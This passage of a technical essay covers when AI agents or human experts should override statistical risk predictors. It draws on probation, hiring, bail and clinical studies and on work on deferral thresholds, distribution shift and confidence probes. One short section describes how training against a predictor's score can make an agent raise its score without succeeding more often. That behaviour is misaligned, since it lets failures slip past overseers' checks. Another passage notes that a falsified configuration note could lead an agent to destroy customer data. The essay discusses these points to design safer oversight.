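But the argument covers all disagreements, and many of them aren't deliberate exceptions. Experts also depart from the formula because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl concede that a few good overrides could be hidden among many careless departures. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen when the formula is right in 70 of the 100 cases.

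| Cases | Number | Formula right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and formula agree | 80 | 58 | 58 |
| Expert sees a special fact | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Expert weighs the usual facts differently | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 66 |

The expert is less accurate than the formula, but using the formula for everything except the four special cases would give 72 correct predictions. Forbidding only the special-case overrides would lower the expert's score to 64. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest teaching experts to generally follow the formula and to override it only when the reason is very strong. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

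A fact can also seem special only because nobody has looked for it elsewhere. Dawes and colleagues describe a test of this at the University of Oregon, where the psychology department used grades and test scores to screen out weak applicants for graduate study. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only the applicants who had passed the screening, but also included any rejected applicant who seemed to have a particular strength not reflected in their grades or scores. The committee didn't notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough for a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength.

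Knowing more about a subject can make people override a rule too often. In an experiment that Dawes and colleagues summarise, people judged which candidates had won a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. Experts and non-experts both averaged fewer, and the experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less.

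### When officers change a risk score

Probation services have produced the largest records of real overrides. An officer scores a person's risk of reoffending with a fixed tool, then may move the person to a higher or lower risk level. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) gives an example close to the broken-leg case, a person with a high score who is physically incapacitated, but most overrides are quite different.

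The biggest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers people under federal supervision in the United States. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) covers a smaller Canadian group, in which most overrides lowered the risk level.

| Study | People | Share with an override | Direction | Predictions after the overrides |
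|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.6% | About 99% upward | AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 among those with an override |
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% upward | Generally worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% upward, 61% downward | AUROC fell among those with an override |

The fall to 0.56 in the federal study mostly reflects a policy about sex offences, not officers' judgement of individual cases. Under this policy, officers moved 12,321 people to a higher level, 93% of them to the highest. Since nearly everyone ended up in the same category, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. When officers used their own discretion, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

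The sex-offence policy worked much like a stop item, but it was poor at predicting arrests. Only 13.6% of the people it covered were arrested within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. However, the study counted any new arrest, while the policy was partly a response to concerns about public safety. An official who thinks a new sexual offence would be much more harmful than a typical new offence could reasonably override the rule to require closer supervision at a lower probability, even if the risk estimate is accurate.

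The officers' reasons rarely resembled the broken-leg case. The most common reason, given in a quarter of the discretionary overrides, was a substance abuse problem. The tool already counts substance abuse, so an officer who raises the score because of it counts it twice.

An AUROC calculated only for people with overrides can't show whether the group as a whole was riskier than its scores implied. An earlier study of 58,524 assessments in the same system, which Cohen and colleagues cite, addresses this more directly. People with an override reoffended about as often as others with the same original risk level, so the officers don't seem to have identified people who were riskier than their scores.

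Closer supervision might also have prevented some offences, making correct warnings look like false alarms. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures describe the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal whether or not supervision prevented offences.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found evidence that an override can itself change the outcome. In Georgia, a tool scores each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommends one of three levels of supervision. They compared people with scores near the boundaries between levels, and used the random assignment of parole officers to separate the effect of an override from differences between the people who did and didn't receive one. Moving people to closer supervision reduced reoffending, while moving them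 to lighter supervision had no significant effect.

The Georgia result is better evidence that the officers made good decisions than that they predicted risk well. They may have identified people who were riskier than their scores indicated, or closer supervision may help almost anyone whose score is near a boundary. The study found no effect from lenient overrides, but the sample included only 941 of them, so a small increase in reoffending could have gone undetected.

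When an agent defers, a person takes over, so an audit of the agent's overrides may not show what the agent would have done. As with the biased records described earlier, the remedy is for the agent to draft its action before it hands over the case.

### Managers and judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides at 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could ignore the ratings. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. The data cover about 91,000 hires and 445 managers after testing began.

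The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because half of the new workers left within about 99 days and training took several weeks. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that introducing the test increased the average stay by about 15%. A one-standard-deviation rise in a hiring group's exception rate was associated with stays about 5% shorter.

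The comparison could be misleading because the data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The green applicants might also have been unusually weak, but this is less likely because those whom managers passed over and hired later stayed about 8% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. As far as the available output figures show, managers also weren't accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

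*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows most clearly how much people differ in their ability to override well. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judge made the decision. Judges departed from 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

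Judges may override the algorithm because they disagree with its prediction or because they are more lenient. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared that group with the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. They measured the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again.

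Outcomes were missing for jailed defendants, because they couldn't miss court or be arrested while on release. Judges received cases almost at random, so the team could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released by looking at the results of judges who released nearly everyone in the same risk group.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. For nearly 70% of the judges, the overrides were no better than random ones.

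The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. Their advantage seems to come from how they used the other information in the case report, such as a note about mental illness. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated the judges using only the algorithm's inputs, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, but the better judges did better, so they were probably using useful information that the model lacked.

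In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

Even with these results, it would be hard to give discretion only to the best judges, because with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could seldom tell reliably which ones. An operator has an advantage here because all copies of an agent use the same model and their overrides can go into one record. A record that mixes model versions would lose much of this advantage.

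### A note that the database is live

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old entries from a database. The external predictor uses the type of task, the agent's token probabilities and the number of failed tool calls to estimate a 0.97 chance of success. This is above the 0.95 threshold for proceeding, which follows from a penalty of 20 for an error and 1 for a deferral. The agent then finds a note in a configuration file that the database is live and customers are using it, but the predictor has no input for this information.

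The note is a fairly good reason to override by Meehl's four features. Whether a database is live is an objective fact, which the agent may be able to confirm by checking recent activity, and no doubtful theory is involved. But that fact interacts with others, since it matters a great deal if the agent is deleting entries and very little if it is only counting them. The note also doesn't make failure almost certain, because the deletion is probably just as likely to work on a live database as on a test copy.

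The note changes the loss from a mistake. If an error on the live database has a loss of 200, the threshold for acting rises to 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. Acting with a 0.97 chance of success now has an expected loss of 0.03 × 200 = 6, compared with 1 for deferring, so the agent should defer even if the predictor's estimate is right. An auditor who checked only whether such cases fail more often than predicted would wrongly conclude that the override was useless.

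The equivalent of Jones would be an agent that decides a task is special because the user "seems to want this done quickly", or because the code "feels" well designed. Both reasons are interpretations with an uncertain link to the result, and the predictor may already account for them through the agent's token probabilities.

An engineer who foresees a danger, such as deletions on a live database, can require the agent to defer every time, regardless of the predictor's estimate. The agent's own reading of the situation is more useful for dangers that nobody listed. For example, it might find a comment saying that a script also sends invoices.

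### Overriding towards deferral and towards action

An agent can override the predictor by deferring a case the predictor would have let through, or by acting on a case the predictor would have deferred. These two kinds of override need very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose an agent flags 20 cases in which the predictor's estimate is above 0.95, and the penalties are again 20 for an error and 1 for a deferral. Deferring all 20 cases gives a total penalty of 20. If acting would have succeeded in 60% of them, it would have produced 8 errors and a penalty of 160, so deferring lowers the total by 140. If acting would have succeeded 97% of the time, its penalty would have been 12 on average, so deferring raises the total by 8.

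Flagging cases for deferral therefore reduces the total loss if more than one in 20 flagged cases would have failed, so the agent can be wrong about most of its warnings and still help. Even if every flag is a false alarm, the policy adds a loss of only 1 per flag.

Overriding the predictor in order to act has the opposite trade-off. Each correct override gains 1 by avoiding a deferral, and each wrong one loses 19 more than deferring would. The agent must succeed in more than 95% of these cases for a net gain, even though their predicted risk is higher.

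The agent needs a long record to show that it can do this. If its true success rate were exactly 95%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The operator therefore needs 59 successes in a row to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate is above 95%. With one failure, the operator needs 93 cases in total. Twenty successes in a row would rule out only rates below about 86%.

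On the live database, where the threshold is 0.995, the same test would need 598 successes in a row. If suitable cases make up one in 200 of the agent's tasks, collecting even 59 of them will take about 11,800 tasks. The cases also have to be similar, because success with one kind of special fact is poor evidence of success with another.

The agent can build this record from drafts, without the risk of acting on unproven overrides. If the true success rate were 80%, acting on 59 of them would lead to a total loss of 236 on average, compared with 59 for deferring them all.

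The two directions also differ in how much harm a false statement can do. If the note that the database is live is out of date, the agent asks for help unnecessarily. If a note falsely says that the database is a test copy, an agent that relies on it may destroy customers' data. Anyone who can edit the file could write such a note on purpose.

### A one-way override

These differences suggest that the agent should be allowed to defer more often than the predictor recommends, but never less often. It would act only if the predictor's estimate is above the threshold and the agent has found no special reason to stop.

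The best objection to allowing overrides comes from the human studies. In the federal system, almost all overrides made supervision stricter, affecting thousands of people without improving the predictions. An officer probably expects more blame for a crime by someone on light supervision than for supervising a harmless person too closely. An agent could similarly use overrides mostly to defer if its training or instructions penalise errors but not needless deferrals.

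Whether that habit wastes money depends on how many failures the agent flags. Suppose the predictor lets through 6,000 cases a month, of which 2% would fail, and the agent flags 600 of them. If the flags are no better than random, the flagged cases include 12 failures. Deferring all 600 cases costs 600, while acting on them would have cost 240, so the company wastes 360 a month. If the flagged cases include 60 of the 120 failures, acting on them would have cost 1,200, so deferring saves 600. The company breaks even at 30 failures, so flagged cases must fail two and a half times as often as the average case the predictor lets through.

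Too many flags can also make reviewers slower or less careful with every deferral. This is a good reason to limit flags but a weaker reason to reject a one-way policy, because an operator can measure the flags and remove the bad ones. The table applies Meehl's remedy to 200 invented flags by counting how many of the agent's recorded drafts would have failed.

| Agent's confidence that the case is special | Flags | Would have failed | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring | Saving |
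|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 12 | 240 | 40 | 200 |
| Medium | 60 | 4 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Low | 100 | 1 | 20 | 100 | −80 |

Accepting all the flags saves 140, but ignoring the low-confidence ones raises the saving to 220. It is unclear whether accepting the medium-confidence flags helps, because two fewer failures would have turned their saving into a loss. The operator can also sort flags by the type of fact, which would have exposed the probation officers' habit of counting substance abuse twice.

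A one-way policy gives up any gain from good overrides towards action. The better bail judges may have made such overrides when they released people against the algorithm's advice. With penalties of 20 for a wrong action and 1 for a needless deferral, each such override gains at most 1, so the policy gives up little unless there are very many such cases. An operator can also allow action on one narrow type of case once the agent's drafts have passed the test of 59.

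Letting the agent add deferrals but not remove them suits high thresholds and makes little sense for low ones. In the content moderation example, if an error costs 1, a review costs 0.64. A needless deferral wastes up to 0.64, while a wrong decision to act loses at most 0.36 more than a review would have cost. The policy therefore leaves the agent free to make the mistake that can cost more.

A flag that keeps recurring for the same reason no longer marks a rare "broken leg" exception. Once there are enough examples, the engineer can add the fact behind the flag to the predictor and fit its weight to the outcomes. If that fact suddenly appears in a large share of cases, the work has probably changed, and correcting cases one at a time won't be enough.

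## What happens when the cases change?

Recht's argument for statistical prediction assumes that future cases will be like past ones, but for a working agent they often aren't. The mix of cases can change (covariate shift), for example if a refund agent starts to receive more disputed claims. The same cases can also turn out differently (concept drift), for example if a bank changes its payment system and refunds that used to go through begin to fail. Most repairs work for only one of these two kinds of change.

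### Changes in the mix and changes in the outcomes

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of its cases are routine, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If only half are routine, the rate falls to 77.5%, even though the agent is as good as before on both kinds of case.

A predictor that can't tell the two kinds of case apart still estimates an 88% chance of success for every case, which is now 10.5 points too high, while one that can tell them apart estimates 95% and 60%, which are still correct. If the mix stays the same but success on routine cases drops to 75%, both predictors are wrong. The table shows the average loss per case when an error has a loss of 5 and a deferral has a loss of 1. With these losses, the agent acts on estimates above 80%.

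| Situation | True success rate | Loss with one score for all cases | Loss with separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 88% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Even mix | 77.5% | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Routine cases succeed only 75% of the time | 72% | 1.40 | 1.20 |

Deferring every case would lose 1. The finer predictor is therefore still useful after the mix changes, but once routine cases start to fail, the operator would do better to defer every case until an engineer has refitted the predictor. A fall in the overall success rate doesn't show which change has happened, so the engineer has to check the rate within each kind of case.

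AUROC can also be misleading here, because it can fall even when a predictor's estimates remain accurate. The finer predictor starts with an AUROC of 0.77. If every case were hard, all the cases would have the same score and its AUROC would fall to 0.50, but its estimate of 60% would still be exactly right.

### How fitted rules age

Medicine has long records of what happens when nobody updates a fitted rule. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In data covering 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the average estimate rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

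Both kinds of change seem to have happened at once. The formula was fixed, so its average estimate could rise only because the recorded risk factors had changed. This suggests that surgeons were operating on riskier patients. Deaths fell anyway, so patients with the same score were doing better than before.

Models for predicting kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals deteriorated in a similar way. Researchers fitted them to admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination. For an agent with a high threshold, overestimating the risk mostly causes needless deferrals, which do less harm than the errors that would follow if the predictor underestimated it.

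Discrimination sometimes falls too. In a test of 104 heart disease models, the median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on new patients. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank. Discrimination can also fall because a model relies on incidental details. A model that detected hip fractures from X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78, but only 0.52 when researchers compared images matched on patient characteristics and on details such as the scanner model. A predictor for agents could similarly depend on a project's name or the format of its logs.

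The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in use than its developer had reported. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the developer's figures as 76% to 83%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of stays.

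Changes in the cases explain only part of this gap. NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, points out that the Michigan team defined sepsis by diagnostic criteria, while the developer had defined it by the treatment patients received. The mix of patients also mattered. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

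Hospitals can tune the second version of the model to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems that did so, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The developer had also switched to a more flexible type of model, so it is unclear how much the tuning helped. Even after tuning, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one copied from another hospital could have been badly wrong.

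Predictors outside medicine also lose accuracy over time. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 data sets about weather, flight delays, hospital waits and share prices. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for later dates without retraining. Accuracy declined, mildly or severely, in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data set, although the team had chosen data without abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted. One neural network predicted well for a year before its errors grew sharply, while a simple regression on the same data stayed accurate. An operator therefore can't tell from the inputs alone when a predictor has become less accurate, and needs to keep checking outcomes.

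These studies didn't measure whether experts' estimates also became less accurate over the same period, so they don't show that judgement stays accurate longer than a rule. The closest evidence is the review by Sanders and colleagues, in which rules still did about as well as doctors when tested in a new period, place or setting. For language models, researchers have compared judgement and rules directly.

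### Does self-assessment hold up better?

An early comparison used BERT, a language model far smaller than today's. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained it to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions were similar to the training questions, and half came from another source, such as news articles or trivia. The model's self-assessment was the probability it gave to its own answer. The external predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It used the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with the model's five highest probabilities.

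The model could answer 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy when they were selected using its self-assessment, and 53.7% when they were selected using the predictor, which was trained only on the familiar kind of question. Adding training examples from a third source, separate from the test source, raised the predictor's result to 56.1%. With a perfect ranking of the questions, the model could have answered 74.9%.

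Self-assessment did worse because the same stated probability corresponded to different accuracy on different questions. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. When all the questions came from a single source, the predictor did only slightly better than self-assessment. But the predictor also depended heavily on the model's probabilities, and without them as inputs, its coverage fell to 24.6%.

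Nguyen (2026) got the opposite result in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The predictor was a regression on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a question's meaning. Nguyen fitted it to 1,000 exam questions and tested it on other exam questions and on trivia.

| Source of the estimate | AUROC on exam questions | AUROC on trivia |
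|---|---|---|
| Predictor fitted to exam questions | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Token probabilities | 0.681 | 0.782 |
| Asking the model if it can answer | 0.605 | 0.703 |

Self-assessment ranked the trivia questions more accurately than it had ranked the exam questions, while the predictor's performance fell almost to chance. But that predictor used only the question, and it had learned which exam topics were hard, which was almost no help with trivia. Kamath and colleagues' predictor also used the model's own probabilities, and it still outperformed self-assessment.

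In the largest study of this problem, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes on models' internal signals. They kept the test questions the same and made the training data progressively less similar to them. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with one of the most robust probes. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers perfectly by quality, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

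| What the probe learned from | Probe, short answers | Model's own probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Model's own probability, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same data set | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| A range of other data sets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
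| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe did better than the model's own probability only when it was trained and tested on the same data set. On long answers, which are closer to an agent's work, the model's probability had no value, and the probe lost most of its value on unfamiliar data. The probe kept more of its accuracy when another language model marked the answers, so these losses partly reflect how Stacey and colleagues measured correctness.

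The columns for the model's own probability are constant because that probability doesn't depend on the probe's training data and the test questions never changed. The table therefore shows how much worse a probe does when its training data come from elsewhere, but not whether self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar questions.

Other studies have found that a probe can lose accuracy and still do better than self-assessment. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a probe predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on code were correct. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed, but the model's own confidence scored 0.64. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a learned calibrator had a lower calibration error than token probabilities (0.08 versus 0.14) when the language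 of maths problems changed.

How well a predictor holds up depends on how much the cases change. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes carried over reasonably well to new data sets in the same field but not consistently to new fields. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) likewise found that probes and separate assessor models often lost their advantage on unfamiliar code and factual questions.

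A probe's accuracy on new tasks also depends on its inputs. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 sets of inputs. Probes using raw internal activations were among the best on familiar data, but those using compact summaries, such as the model's highest output probabilities, kept more of their accuracy on new tasks. This agrees with Kamath and colleagues' success with a few output probabilities and with Nguyen's failure with question embeddings.

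On balance, self-assessment usually loses less of its ranking ability than a predictor fitted to raw activations or to the question alone. This is a good reason to include the model's own probabilities in an external predictor, but a weaker reason to use self-assessment by itself. A threshold also needs calibrated numbers, and the same confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different kinds of cases.

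### Repairs and their assumptions

Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a guarantee that holds even if the predictor is poor. In its usual form, as Lin and colleagues describe it, it produces a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. An agent could act when the set contains a single answer and defer otherwise. But the guarantee applies to all cases together, not separately to those on which the agent acts.

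Another version controls how many failures get past the threshold. An engineer collects the predictor's estimates for 99 past failures and sets the threshold at the fifth highest. If the next failure is like the earlier ones, its estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A poor predictor makes the threshold higher, so the agent defers more often, but the 5% chance stays the same.

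The argument requires the old and new failures to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the bank's new payment system makes ordinary-looking refunds fail, the new failures will have higher estimates than the old ones, and more than 5% will get through. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the share of failures that get through. If failures rise from 200 to 1,000 a month but look the same as before, 50 will get through instead of 10.

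Reweighting corrects for a change in the mix of cases. In the earlier example, an engineer with 1,000 old records can count each of the 200 hard cases 2.5 times and each of the 800 routine cases 0.625 times. The weighted success rate is 77.5%, which is correct for the even mix, and the engineer needs no new outcomes to calculate it. The same weights can restore a conformal guarantee.

However, reweighting works only if the engineer can identify the kinds of case, the success rate within each kind hasn't changed, and the old records include every kind. It is also unreliable when the old records contain few cases of a kind that is now common. If hard cases now make up half of all cases but only 10 of the 1,000 old records, each of those records would have to count 50 times, and half of the estimate would depend on those ten.

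Adaptive thresholds need no assumption about which cases will arrive. To aim for a 5% error rate, the system raises the threshold by 0.0095 after each failure and lowers it by 0.0005 after each success. After N actions, the threshold has risen by

0.01 × (failures − 0.05N).

If the threshold starts at 0.90, it can't rise much above 1, because the agent stops acting once it passes 1. So whatever cases arrive, the number of failures can't exceed 5% of the agent's actions by more than about 11. This limit holds only if the system receives each outcome before the next decision. If outcomes take a month to arrive, the agent may make errors for a month before the threshold adjusts. And if the threshold does pass 1, it stays there, because the agent no longer acts and so has no successes to lower it.

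Some systems detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far a new case is from the recorded ones. The simplest policy is to defer all distant cases. Kamath and colleagues consider this too cautious, because their model was right on 40% to 50% of questions from most unfamiliar sources. Whether it is too cautious depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a deferral. If the model should answer only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right, most of those questions should go to a reviewer anyway.

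Stacey and colleagues tried a less drastic policy, which relies less on the probe and more on the model's own probability as a case gets further from the training data. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 to 0.61 on unfamiliar data, at least as good as the model's own probability. It helped little on long answers, because the model's own probability was useless there. The method also ranks cases in batches, so an engineer would have to adapt it for an agent that handles them one at a time. A detector also can't identify refunds that look the same as before but now fail.

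Refitting the predictor on recent outcomes can correct both kinds of change. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of QRISK, a British score for heart disease risk whose developers update it every year. But refitting a whole model on a small amount of new data risks overfitting, according to *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*. When the ranking is still good and only the overall level is wrong, as with EuroSCORE, the engineer can instead add or subtract a constant from the log-odds.

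Refitting works only if outcomes arrive faster than the work changes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model on new data takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. An agent that fails 2% of the time needs 5,000 to 10,000 runs to produce that many failures.

### When the model is replaced

A company may replace its agent's model before it has that many runs, and most of its records will then describe an agent it no longer uses. Some of what a predictor learned still applies to the new model, because tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Nguyen fitted a predictor to one model's exam results and used it to predict the results of two other models on the same exam. Its AUROCs were 0.663 to 0.675, about the same as those of predictors fitted to each model's own results. The general correctness predictor described earlier also worked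 on a stronger model that wasn't in its training data.

But even if the predictor still ranks cases correctly for the new model, its estimated chances of success may be too high or too low. If the old model succeeded on 88% of cases and the new one succeeds on 96%, an unadjusted predictor will cause many needless deferrals. The same token probability may also indicate a different chance of success in the new model. The engineer can check both before the switch by running the new model on a few hundred stored tasks with known outcomes, using a test copy of any system the agent could change.

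Self-assessment has this problem too. Stated confidence needs no record of past cases, but an operator needs one to choose a threshold or rescale the scores. When Nguyen asked the three models whether they could answer exam questions, the AUROC was 0.562 for Qwen and 0.638 for Mistral, so a confidence score that is useful in one model may be much less useful in its replacement.

### Deferred cases have no outcome

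If the predictor overestimates the agent's chance of success on a type of case, the agent acts, some of the actions fail, and the recorded failures correct the estimate. An underestimate persists because it leads the agent to defer, and deferred cases leave no record of whether the agent would have succeeded.

A similar problem arises in medicine, where clinicians act on a model's warnings to prevent the predicted harm, which changes the outcomes used to judge the model (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*). *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends predicting what would happen under a specific treatment. For an agent, the equivalent is to predict the chance of success if the agent acts, not the chance that the case ends well after a person takes over.

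The agent can still draft decisions for deferred cases, as described earlier, but it only needs to do this for a random sample. Suppose the agent defers 400 cases a month with estimates between 0.90 and 0.95. It drafts decisions for a random 100 of these, while reviewers decide all 400. If 99 of the drafts would have succeeded, acting on such cases would lose about 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 per case, compared with 1 for deferring. Lowering the threshold to include them would therefore save about 400 × 0.80 = 320 a month.

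The sample has to be random, because the measured success rate will be too high if reviewers choose cases that look safe. When the engineer refits the predictor, each of the 100 drafts should count four times, because it represents four deferred cases. A conformal threshold needs these trials too, since its list of past failures should include cases in which the agent would have failed if it hadn't deferred.

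Some outcomes, such as whether a customer accepts a settlement, appear only if the agent really acts. If the agent's true success rate on these cases is 92%, each real trial loses 1.6 on average, compared with 1 for a deferral, so 100 trials lose an extra 60. That loss may be acceptable for finding out whether the threshold is too high, but not when actions are irreversible and the losses much larger. Those actions should stay in a test copy.

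### Training against the predictor

A company might also use the predictor's score to train the agent. The predictor was accurate because certain features of a run tended to accompany success when nobody was rewarding the agent for them. Once a high score earns a reward, training favours anything that raises the score, whether or not it makes success more likely. Scores can then rise faster than the success rate, and more failures will pass the same threshold.

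The same thing can happen to self-assessment if training rewards an agent for sounding confident. The calibration rewards used by Damani and colleagues and by Hathidara are safer because they compare the agent's confidence with the outcome. A company that trains its agent should therefore reward recorded outcomes and keep the deferral predictor out of the training. After each round of training, it should also compare the predictor's scores with the outcomes of a random sample of runs, because the new agent may succeed less often than those scores suggest.

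## Does predicting failure better lead to better deferral?

Better prediction of failure improves deferral only if the response to an alarm does more good than harm. A system can respond by interrupting the agent, restarting it, switching to another model or passing the case to a person. The same alarm can help with one response and do harm with another.

### A critic that made an agent worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained an external critic to predict when an agent would fail. The critic was a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from past runs, each labelled with the run's final outcome. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on steps from new tasks. Up to three times per run, when the critic estimated a chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

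On HotPotQA questions, even with the best version of the system for each model, the critic lowered the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% and that of Qwen-3-8B from 57% to 55%. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70% with the best version and fell to 67% with the worst.

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, which Vasudev and colleagues call a recovery, or spoil one that would have succeeded, a disruption. Let F be the share of runs that would fail without the critic and S the share that would succeed. If the critic's interruptions rescue a share r of the failures and spoil a share d of the successes, the success rate changes by

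Fr − Sd.

Suppose an agent fails on 20% of runs (F = 0.2), and the critic rescues 30% of those failures (r = 0.3) but spoils 15% of the runs that would have succeeded (d = 0.15). Out of 100 runs, the critic rescues 20 × 0.3 = 6 and spoils 80 × 0.15 = 12, so the success rate falls by 6 percentage points. With these values of r and d, the critic breaks even when F = d/(r + d) = 1/3, and an agent that fails less often than that does better without it.

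A more accurate critic would interrupt fewer good runs, but the possible gain is limited. If d fell to zero in this example and r stayed the same, the success rate would rise by only 6 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the same limit on HotPotQA by counting the rescued runs and ignoring the spoiled ones. Perfect prediction would have raised success by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised success more, by 6.7 to 11.0 points, but this requires twice the compute and a perfect judge, and it is impossible if the first run has already sent the payment.

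However, the critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. The test steps came from only 21 tasks, so it could have scored well largely by identifying the hard tasks. In one round of 100 questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own, yet the critic interrupted 78 of the runs at least three times. At least 36 of those 78 runs were therefore on questions that Qwen had answered correctly without the critic. In another test, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time with the critic, 49% with random interruptions at the same rate, and 57% with no interruptions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a critic with a high AUROC can interrupt at the wrong times than that well-timed interruptions are useless.

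Most of the harm came early. In every spoiled HotPotQA run, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. For instance, Qwen immediately answered a question about Cantonese slang correctly with "Gweilo", but after three alarms it answered in Chinese characters instead of English. With MiniMax, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46% because repeated interruptions used up the 15 allowed steps. Vasudev and colleagues suggest not interrupting during the first two steps, which recovers 2 to 3 points.

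### The 50-task pilot

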